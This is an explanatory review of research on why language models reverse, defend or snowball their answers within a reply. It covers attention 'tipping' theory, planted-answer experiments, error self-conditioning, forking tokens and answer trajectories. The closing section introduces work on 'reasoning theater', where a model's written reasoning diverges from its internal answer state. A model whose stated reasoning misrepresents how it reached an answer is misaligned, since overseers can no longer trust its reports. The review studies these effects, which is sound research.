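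Strong knowledge could have the same effect. GPT-4 usually rejected its own false claims in a new session, and it may reverse itself when it recognizes a false claim in the same way partway through a reply. The sentence about the Oder looks like an example.

Fingscheidt and colleagues got that sentence while changing a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. With no minimum probability, the model named a river that doesn't exist, the "Ocker". With a minimum of 6 percent, it named the Oste, a real river but the wrong one, and did not correct itself. The contradiction appeared at 15 percent, the strictest setting. They suggest that narrower sampling made the model more truthful about its mistake. One reply at each setting can't establish that, but the reply at 15 percent shows that a reversal doesn't require a very unlikely token.

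### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show how these factors combine. Suppose a model opens with the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.7. After a wrong opening, it still derives the correct result with probability 0.8. If it does, it notices the conflict and openly corrects itself with probability 0.6. There are then four possible outcomes:

- It retracts its opening: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 33.6 percent.
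- It derives the right result but leaves the wrong opening standing, an unmarked contradiction: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 22.4 percent.
- It defends the wrong opening throughout: 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent.
- It is right from the start: 30 percent.

The next table halves each probability in turn.

| Change | Retraction | Unmarked contradiction | Defended error | Right from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 22.4% | 14% | 30% |
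| Wrong opening, 0.7 to 0.35 | 16.8% | 11.2% | 7% | 65% |
| Correct derivation, 0.8 to 0.4 | 16.8% | 11.2% | 42% | 30% |
| Noticing the conflict, 0.6 to 0.3 | 16.8% | 39.2% | 14% | 30% |

Retractions fall to 16.8 percent in all three cases, but only the first change makes the model more accurate at the start. Halving the chance of a correct derivation makes the model defend three times as many errors. Halving the chance of noticing leaves the total reversal rate at 56 percent, but more of the reversals are unmarked. A drop in retractions could therefore mean that a model has become better or worse.

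Better reasoning can also increase reversals. If the model always derived the correct result after a wrong opening, reversals would rise from 56 to 70 percent of replies, and the model would never defend a wrong opening.

Snowballing is the case where a model that opens with a wrong answer is unlikely to derive the correct one afterward. In 2023, GPT-4 opened with a wrong answer on about 83% of Zhang and colleagues' questions and almost never recovered, so it went on to defend nearly all of those wrong answers. This example leaves out replies that open correctly and then go wrong.

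### Competition inside attention

In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, propose a mechanism by which a model can change its position without reasoning its way to the new one. They place it in attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head compares the current token's vector (a list of numbers) with the vector of every token so far, then takes an average that gives closer matches more weight.

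The basic model has a single attention head and three main kinds of content: the prompt (*A*), good output (*B*) and bad output (*D*). Each can stand for a word or for a group of phrases with similar meanings. At each step, the model outputs whichever of *B* and *D* has the larger dot product with the average. This is the same multiplying and adding that scores tokens in the seahorse case.

At first the average is just *A*, so the reply starts well if *A·B* is larger than *A·D*. Every *B* that the model writes then pulls the average closer to *B*. This ought to make the next *B* safer, but it does the opposite if *B·D* is larger than *B·B*, which can happen when *D* points in a similar direction to *B* and is a longer vector. Good output then gradually builds up a preference for bad output. The number of good outputs before the change is

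n = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B)]

rounded up, where the sum runs over every item *P* in the prompt. The top of the fraction is the prompt's total pull towards *B*, and the bottom is the pull towards *D* that each *B* adds.

Johnson and Huo give an example with *A* = (0.383, −0.321, 0), *B* = (0.820, 0, 0) and *D* = (0.866, 0.500, 0). The prompt's pull towards *B* is 0.196, and each *B* in the output adds 0.074 towards *D*. Two *B*s add only 0.148, but three add 0.222, which exceeds 0.196, so the fourth output is *D*, the bad one. The output then stays bad because *D·D* is larger than *D·B*.

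The formula allows two other outcomes. If the prompt already favours *D*, the reply is bad from the start, and if *B·D* is smaller than *B·B*, a reply that starts well never turns bad. Swapping the labels gives a change from bad to good, so the theory could in principle cover a reply that moves from a wrong "no" to a right "yes". It also explains the snowballing puzzle differently, since here the model's own earlier text drives the model away from its position.

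### How well the tipping theory has done in tests

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested the formula on six small models, including OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The models have between 124 and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They asked each model three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", for a total of 18 cases. To find *B* and *D*, they averaged the model's internal states over six good and six bad phrases.

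The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 cases, or in 15 of 16 excluding two borderline ones. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 of the 18. In those 13 cases the reply was bad from the start rather than reversing, so only about five cases bear on changes partway through a reply.

The test is also partly circular. To make their prediction, Johnson and Huo let the model write one token and then compared its internal state with *B* and *D*. They used the same comparison to record when the model tipped, so when it tipped immediately, the prediction and the observation were almost the same measurement.

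In a separate check based on meaning, Claude and human readers labelled 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and the labels matched the internal measurement in 16 of 18 cases. However, "bad" included off-topic and degenerate text, which models this small easily produce.

Both mismatches involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector lies near the bad phrases even though the sentence is true. This seriously weakens a theory of reversals, because many reversals are little more than a negation. For example, the two halves of the Oder sentence differ mainly by the words "does not".

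Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added Pythia-12B and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. They also tracked the preference between *B* and *D* through the model's layers. On the flat-Earth question, the preference slightly favoured the good answer in the earliest layers, then shifted to the bad one and grew to 405 times its early size.

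Johnson and Huo's evidence from commercial chatbots is indirect, because outsiders cannot read those models' internal vectors. It includes 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. A larger share of bad content earlier in a conversation made a bad next message more likely, while the length of the conversation made no clear difference. Johnson and Huo argue that rival explanations don't fit the full pattern. But a model that continues in the style of the existing text would also write worse messages after worse ones, and the data show changes between replies rather than within a single reply.

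Some outside evidence supports the underlying physics. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, used the weights of GPT-2's attention heads to predict which token would dominate in a given context. When they suppressed the heads that best matched the theory, the output probabilities shifted as expected. They studied how GPT-2 chooses the next token and did not test when a change occurs partway through a reply.

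### From GPT-2 to current models

Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the theory from one layer to any number of layers in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*. They found that GPT-2 still tips into repetition when they remove everything but attention. It also does so when the software always picks the most likely token, so tipping does not require randomness. In their equations, each extra layer restores some of the prompt's influence, which delays tipping, though in one version the delay soon levels off.

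Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, call their account "extremely simplified" and compare it to a paper plane beside modern aviation. To solve their equations, they left out the model's record of word order, used one attention head per layer where real models have many, and replaced the matrices that a model learns in training with ones that leave their input unchanged.

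Post-training is a larger obstacle, because none of the seven models in the timing tests had been through the training that makes a chatbot. Johnson and Huo accept that such training could separate *B* and *D* enough to prevent tipping on a given subject, but add that a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring it back. Under the theory, then, a current chatbot could either tip or stay stable, depending on vectors that nobody has measured in the leading commercial models. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, presents the work as a way to predict when locally run models will go wrong, and it has the most support in small models of that kind. Researchers could repeat the timing tests on larger chatbots with downloadable weights.

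The theory also fits repetitive replies better than replies that work through a problem. It models good output as the same vector repeated, which describes GPT-2 stuck in a loop fairly well. When a reply works through a problem, each sentence adds something new, and the new material may be what changes the answer.

Researchers can use that difference to compare the theories. If early commitment explains Claude's reply about 2027, the change depends on the date that Claude wrote after its "No", and removing the date from the text should make a reversal less likely. If the simplified attention theory explains it, the timing of the change depends on the prompt and the amount of text supporting "No", and Claude could have reversed itself without writing the date.

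## Experiments that put an earlier answer in the context

One could experiment on the prefix by removing the date from Claude's reply and letting the model continue. Researchers have run many similar experiments, though they usually add text rather than remove it. They keep the question fixed, put an answer they chose where the model's earlier answer would be, and measure how the next answer changes.

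Two answers from a model may agree because the first influenced the second, or because the same knowledge produced both. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 may have defended a wrong "no" because it had written "no", or because whatever led it to write "no" was still affecting its output. Researchers can separate these explanations by putting an earlier answer in the context themselves and comparing its effect with that of the alternative answer. Any consistent difference in what follows comes from the planted text.

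### One planted word

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) applied this design to 22 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 0.5 to about 73 billion parameters. The test consists of six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For chess, the questions include whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. The model sees one question with "Yes" or "No" inserted as its own reply, then answers a different question about the same thing. Pairing the questions in both orders gives 3,600 pairs, and the "Yes" and "No" versions of each conversation differ by exactly one token.

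Armstrong measured the change in log-odds. Suppose that on the second question, the model gives "Yes" 80 percent and "No" 20 percent after a planted "Yes", but gives each 50 percent after a planted "No". The odds of "Yes" are 4 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and 0, so changing the planted word shifts the log-odds by 1.39.

Log-odds can change a lot when the probability barely changes. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies the odds by about ten, but the model will nearly always answer "Yes" in either case. The post-trained models gave their second answer a probability of at least 99 percent in about two thirds of the pairs, so many of the measured shifts would not have changed the answer. The planted word moved the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and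 by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest.

The earlier answer made some models more likely to give the same answer next and others less likely. The table gives the share of pairs in which putting a "Yes" in the context made another "Yes" more likely. A base model is one that has not been through post-training.

| Model | Pairs in which "Yes" favoured another "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% |
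| Mistral-7B, base | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% |

Repulsion can be consistent, since someone who has just called chess a sport might reasonably be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. Attraction can also be inconsistent. Qwen3-0.6B became more likely to call a tomato a vegetable after calling it a fruit, apparently because it was repeating the word "Yes" more than keeping to a position.

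Some of the repulsion in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 must be inconsistent, though, because only 12 percent of pairs attract. Five of the six questions about social groups ask for a favourable judgement, such as whether most nurses are honest or competent, and a "Yes" to one should normally make a "Yes" to another more likely. Pairs of favourable judgements make up about 17 percent of the whole set, so even if every attracting pair were of this sort, some favourable judgements would still have made others less likely.

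The result also depends on the role the system prompt gives the model. In the main test, the prompt asks the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. When Armstrong instead described the model as a helpful assistant, the share for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12 to 81 percent. The other five models in this comparison changed much less, so this is evidence that a persona can alter self-conditioning, but not that it usually does.

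Armstrong then looked for the planted answer inside the models. A model's internal state is a list of numbers. Armstrong subtracted the state after "No" from the state after "Yes" and averaged the differences over many questions, which gave one direction of change per model. Armstrong then held the state's position along that direction at its average for ordinary text, across a range of layers. At most 17 percent of the planted word's effect remained in any model, compared with 75 percent or more when the same was done with a random direction.

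The models therefore seem to record "Yes" or "No" in much the same way whatever the topic, while the next question determines how they use the record. Pushing the state along the shared direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 0 to 21 percent of questions in three base models, and for 14 to 49 percent in their post-trained versions. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction also reversed about a third of the model's answers to single questions with nothing planted, so the direction is not purely a record of the earlier answer.

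### Keeping an answer that is still visible

Armstrong's second question always differs from the first, so the test measures how a model's answer to one question affects its answers to related ones. In a reversal, the model changes its answer to the same question. Researchers at Google DeepMind and University College London tested whether a model keeps its first answer when that answer is visible and when it is hidden.

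In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice. The second prompt showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. That model's advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The researchers tested 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions.

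On average, Gemma changed its earlier answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5 percent when it could not. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed about 12 percent of hidden ones. Those changes came from random sampling (the temperature was 1.0) and small differences in the prompt, and showing Gemma its earlier answer eliminated them.

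A visible answer also made the model more confident than it should have been, by 21 percentage points on average when the advice was blank. Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal reasoner that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose it is 80 percent sure of answer *b*, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks *a*. Its confidence in *b* should become

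(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63 percent,

a fall of 17 points that leaves *b* the better choice. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. A fall of that size here would take it to about 37 percent, and the answer would change. Supporting advice moved the model only about 10 percent more than it should have.

Even an adviser with 50 percent accuracy on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss, could change a hidden answer more than half the time if Gemma's initial confidence was below about 77 percent.

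Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why models tend to keep an answer they can see. Simple copying is not enough to explain it. On a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own correct answers. The effect was just as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, which counts against the explanation that models trust text in front of them over facts they have to recall.

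The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Answers then changed in 33.2 percent of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden, so the effect depended on the answer's attribution as well as its visibility. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

Models treat an opinion in a similar way, even one they would not normally hold. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested models on 56 debatable claims, such as that employers should be allowed to track their employees. To find each model's usual stance, they asked it 50 times. They then planted the opposite stance, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's view. They also gave the models maths problems about shapes, with and without planted wrong answers.

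| Model | Maths score, nothing planted | Maths score, two wrong replies planted | Departs from usual stance, nothing planted | Opposite stance planted as its own | Opposite stance from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 1.8% | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 22.9% | 9.0% |

All three models shifted more in response to a stance presented as their own than to one presented as the user's, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the least accuracy on the maths problems but shifted the most on opinions. A maths problem gives a model something to check a planted answer against, while a debatable claim mostly doesn't.

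Nam and colleagues count it as a failure when a model departs from its usual stance. In a study of reversals, however, a model that adopts the planted stance is being consistent, because it agrees with its own apparent earlier replies. About 60 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and nearly 80 percent of the other two models' answers contradicted those replies, so the models usually did not adopt the planted opinion.

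### Errors that lead to more errors

Earlier text can also make a model less accurate without committing it to any particular answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a long but very easy task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gave one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, answering without a reasoning trace, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

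Accuracy might have fallen because of the conversation's length or because of the mistakes already in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors planted in the history rose. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but their size didn't help with the planted errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from next-token prediction, because a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of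 mistakes.

The right total changes every turn in this task, so the model has no position to defend. Self-conditioning can therefore mean either holding to an earlier answer or continuing at an earlier level of accuracy. Either would lead a model to correct fewer wrong openings.

When the Qwen3 models used a reasoning trace, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have worked out each step afresh because the software deletes the traces from earlier turns. The traces the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second reason. Removing the history also helped models without traces, while asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

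Repeating a single mistake adds to its effect. Nam and colleagues put the same wrong answer in one to five earlier replies, and the user only repeated the question each time. The next table averages three small models' scores over six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Nothing planted | One mistake | Five mistakes | Share of score lost, one mistake | Share of score lost, five mistakes |
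|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 17% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 41% | 62% |

The models were mostly repeating the planted answer, not just becoming less accurate. Nam and colleagues chose each planted mistake at random from the wrong options, so on graduate-level science questions with four options, about a third of a model's wrong answers should match it by chance. After ten planted mistakes, between 75 and 99 percent of wrong answers matched, across seven models.

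### Recognising an error without escaping it

A retraction marks an earlier statement as wrong but leaves it in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come close to answering whether such a statement still influences the model. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. The eight tasks covered maths, science, code and puzzles. They kept only problems that the models supplying the drafts sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

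These are some of the scores on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

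GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little, and nothing on some other competition problems. The smaller open-weight models often lost a lot.

In the puzzle Game of 24, models given a wrong draft tried new solutions but built them in a similar way to the draft. The player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count how many edits turn one attempt into another. Attempts that followed a wrong draft were fewer edits away from it than attempts made from scratch were.

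Cheng and colleagues then stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Scores were still well below those without a draft on every benchmark except a broad test of knowledge, and attempts at the Game of 24 still resembled the draft.

They also looked at only the attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models recovered most or all of their no-draft accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. On problems from the 2024 AIME, it solved 28.5 percent after rejecting the draft, compared with 17.5 percent over all attempts with a wrong draft and 51.9 percent with no draft. The comparison is loose, since a model may reject drafts more often on some problems than on others. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after rejecting a draft raised its accuracy in those attempts from 28.5 to 52.9 percent, which suggests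 that spotting an error and escaping its influence are separate skills.

The drafts mostly came from other models, but a model's own work can have the same effect. When Cheng and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its previous solution to improve, its accuracy gradually declined. Its accuracy improved when they instead took the most common answer from independent attempts.

The GPT-OSS-20B results make it more plausible that self-conditioning added to answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6, because each 48 that Claude rejected stayed in the text.

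### What decides whether an earlier answer holds

These results disagree about whether it matters whose answer the model is given. Gemma 3 12B stopped favouring a visible answer once the prompt credited it to another model, but drafts by other models still worsened the performance of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The difference may come from what the planted text contains. Gemma's prompt showed a single letter, which gives a model little to build on if it isn't the model's own choice, while a draft contains several steps of working that any model can reuse.

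The experiments also gave conflicting results on reasoning traces. Qwen3 models with traces ignored a wholly wrong history in the running-total task, but Qwen3-32B scored more than 20 points lower on the AIME problems after one wrong draft. The running-total task did not require the model to look back at its mistakes, whereas in the AIME experiment Cheng and colleagues told it to examine the draft, which brought the faulty working into its reasoning. Traces may protect a model only when they leave out the earlier error.

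Knowing the answer protects some models better than others. Gemma's confidence in its first answer predicted well whether it would keep it. In the maths test by Nam and colleagues, the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually solved also tended to be the ones it solved despite planted mistakes (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Some models will therefore abandon an answer they can normally work out because a wrong one is already in the context.

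A model is most likely to reverse its position when something in the context contradicts it. Gemma kept all of its visible answers when it received no opposing advice, but changed almost two in five when it did. In Claude's reply about 2027, the date could have had the same effect as the advice. But the advice to Gemma was presented as coming from an outside source, and nobody has shown that a model gives as much weight to a contrary result it has just written itself.

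### From earlier turns to a single reply

All five studies put the planted text in an earlier turn or a draft, whereas a reversal happens inside one reply. The basic mechanism is the same, because an earlier turn and an earlier sentence are both part of the prefix, and the model processes them with the same attention heads. If one word in a previous turn can shift the next answer, an opening "No" should be able to shift the rest of the same reply.

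The size of the effect may differ within a single reply. In most of these experiments, a prompt comes between the first answer and the second, and it may invite a change, as when the user repeats the question without comment. Within a single reply, only text the model itself writes can prompt it to reconsider, so it may be more likely to keep its opening position.

A planted answer may also be one the model would rarely give. A model that writes "No" itself usually already had some leaning towards "No", which can keep supporting the answer. Planted answers may therefore be easier to abandon than real ones, in which case these experiments would underestimate how often a model keeps its first answer.

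The protective effect of a reasoning trace is the finding least certain to apply within a single reply. Qwen3's earlier traces were no longer in its context by turn 100, but within one reply the whole trace normally stays in context. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, the model repeated outdated conclusions, which also suggests that a fresh start matters more than the reasoning itself.

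Prefilling comes closer to a real reversal because it plants the words in the same reply. Researchers use it as a control in experiments on internal states and to test whether a refusal will hold. Planting errors partway through a model's reasoning comes closer still. A model can recover from a wrong statement, as in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, or defend it, as in the snowballing experiment. None of the five studies here measures how often a model withdraws a planted opening after writing out a result that contradicts it.

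## Experiments that regenerate a reply from each point

Researchers can cut a model's reply short at successive points and have the model finish it many times from each one. This shows how the spread of final answers changes as the reply grows. Unlike planting an answer, which shows what a model does with words somebody else chose, this method keeps the model's own words.

This method would work well on Claude's reply about 2027. If 30 percent of continuations starting just after "No" ended in yes, compared with 95 percent of those starting just after the date, then the date would have caused the reversal, as the early-commitment theory predicts. If 95 percent of continuations starting just after "No" already ended in yes, the reversal was likely from the first word and the date made little difference.

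### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed the method and applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each position in a single reply, they listed up to ten tokens that the model might have written there with a probability of at least 5 percent. For each token, they had the model write 30 continuations starting from it. Google's Gemini Flash then picked out the final answer from each continuation.

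The spread of answers at position *t* is an average over the possible tokens:

o_t = Σ_w p(w) × o_{t,w}

Here p(w) is the probability that the model gave token *w*, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers across continuations that start with *w*. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent. If 90 percent of continuations from the first end in answer A, but only 20 percent of those from the second do, A's share at that point is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent. Once the software picks a token, the share rises to 90 percent or drops to 20 percent. A token whose choice sharply changes the likely final answer is called a forking token.

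One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Among continuations from early points in the reply, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from that point on gave Mia Sara as the answer, an actress born on June 19 of a different year. The reply then credited her with a film she was not in.

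This example shows how one token can commit a model to an answer, after which self-conditioning produces more false claims, as in the snowballing experiment. It is not a reversal, because the reply never named Robin Tunney. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might.

The reply to a physics question came closer to an unmarked contradiction. It set out an equation that gives 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then stated the result as 9.8. At the first digit, the model had assigned a probability of 54 percent to "9" and 29 percent to "8". Since 9.8 m/s² is the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface, the model may have reproduced it from memory, much as Claude Mythos Preview did with variable names.

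Some forking tokens looked trivial. In a school maths problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point and used a statistical test to look for sudden changes. They also estimated each reply's chance of "surviving", meaning that the software samples the whole reply without picking a token that would cause a large change in the distribution. On a question with two possible answers, their threshold for a large change is equivalent to about 42 percentage points.

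| Task | Replies with a sudden change | Average chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 30% | 33% |
| School maths | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions | 43% | 13% |
| Factual questions with several steps | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |

The two columns of coin-flip results appear to contradict each other because they measure different things. The first covers changes along the reply the model wrote. The second also covers tokens it might have written instead, which can lead to a different answer but don't appear in the original reply. Each of these tokens may be improbable, but the model has many chances to pick one in a long reply.

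### Separating a real change from sampling noise

With only 30 continuations per token, some of the movement in these curves is chance. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Forking Fast*. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The experiments used 100 multiple-choice exam questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a reasoning model. The main data set has 200 continuations for each possible token, or for each sentence for the reasoning model. Two questions have 1,000.

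If the true share of an answer is *p*, the share measured from *S* continuations has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/S). For a true share of 50 percent, that is 9.1 percentage points with 30 continuations, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. With 30 continuations each, the shares measured at two neighbouring points in the reply can easily differ by ten percentage points even when the true share is the same at both.

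On logarithmic axes, the measured noise fell with a slope of −0.49, very close to the −0.5 that the formula predicts. With 1,000 continuations, the curves were smooth except for a few sharp jumps. The small wobbles in curves made from fewer continuations therefore come from the sampling, while the sharp jumps come from the model.

*Forking Fast* uses this difference to recover an accurate curve from fewer continuations. An algorithm first divides the reply into segments within which the answers stay about the same. A penalty for each extra boundary makes it less likely to count small fluctuations as changes. The method then averages neighbouring points within each segment, giving closer ones more weight, but not across boundaries, so real jumps stay sharp. It sets the penalty and the amount of averaging by fitting the curve to four fifths of the continuations and checking it against the rest.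 When the reply was cut every four tokens, 30 continuations processed this way were as accurate as about 100 unprocessed ones.

The method is weakest at large jumps, which a study of reversals would most need to measure. On the 21 questions with jumps of at least 20 percentage points, the processed curves were slightly less accurate than the raw ones. Cutting only every 16 tokens missed most of the detail around a jump. A researcher who suspects a reversal at a particular sentence would do better to cut at every token near it, though this requires generating more continuations.

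These results also make the 2024 study's survival estimates less secure. The estimates compare individual tokens using 30 continuations for each, so noise could make some tokens look like forks. The sudden rise in "Mia Sara" answers is too large to be noise.

### Answer trajectories

Regenerating continuations takes a lot of compute. Analysing one GPT-3.5 reply took about a million tokens, and reasoning traces are much longer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). After each sentence of a trace, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, which forced the model to answer immediately. The resulting sequence of answers is the answer trajectory. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

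In many of the changes in these trajectories, the model switched to another answer for up to three sentences, then returned to the first. Datta and colleagues report about three such flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Their figures, averaged over the models, are about 1.6 for multiple-choice questions and 4.6 for numerical ones. To find lasting changes, they counted a new answer only if it held for several sentences in a row.

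| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Traces with no change | Changes per trace | Lasting changes per trace | Short-lived flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 3.40 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Sampling noise cannot explain the flips on the first two tasks, because Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable answer rather than drawing one at random. But a fall in an answer's probability from 51 to 49 percent can then count as a change, just as a fall from 95 to 5 percent does. A sentence that merely considers option B might also briefly make B the most likely answer. Datta and colleagues likewise treat the flips as local instability rather than revised conclusions.

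In the reported results for Qwen3-4B, the model's answer changed on only 32 percent of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The rate of change varied widely between tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but its answer changed at least once on about four in five numerical questions.

In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut reasoning traces at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". They had the model continue reasoning from each cut to a new final answer, instead of forcing it to answer immediately. They tested seven models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. When the original trace had reached the right answer, most continuations reached it too. When the original answer was wrong, the continuations' answers tended to vary, which makes variation a possible warning sign of an error.

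In some cases, most of the continuations reached the correct answer although the original trace did not. In one example, the most common answer was 96, which was correct, but the original trace ended in 50. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy on the 2024 problems by up to 13 percentage points, or four problems out of 30, but accuracy fell in two of the model comparisons. Even so, the results suggest that some traces go wrong late, after passing through many points from which the model would usually have succeeded.

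Hammoud and colleagues generated the original traces by always picking the most likely token, and in one version of the test they generated the continuations the same way. Each continuation should then have reproduced the rest of the original trace, yet the answers still varied. This is probably because they rebuilt the prompt around each partial trace and gave each continuation a fresh limit of 8,192 tokens. If so, small differences in set-up can change a model's final answer even when it always picks the most likely token.

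### Changes that the reply never mentions

A flip in a trajectory is a change in the answer the model would give if forced to stop, while a reversal is a change in what it writes. The forced answer can flip three times in a trace that still reads as one steady argument, because the forced answers don't appear in the text. It can also stay the same while the model repeatedly writes "wait".

The curves of final answers have the opposite limitation, because a reply that opens with "no" and ends with "yes" is counted the same as one that says "yes" throughout. To measure reversals, researchers would have to record the position each continuation states along the way as well as its final one.

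In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change directly in DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict from the model's internal state at each step which answer it was heading for. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the steps where the written text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation.

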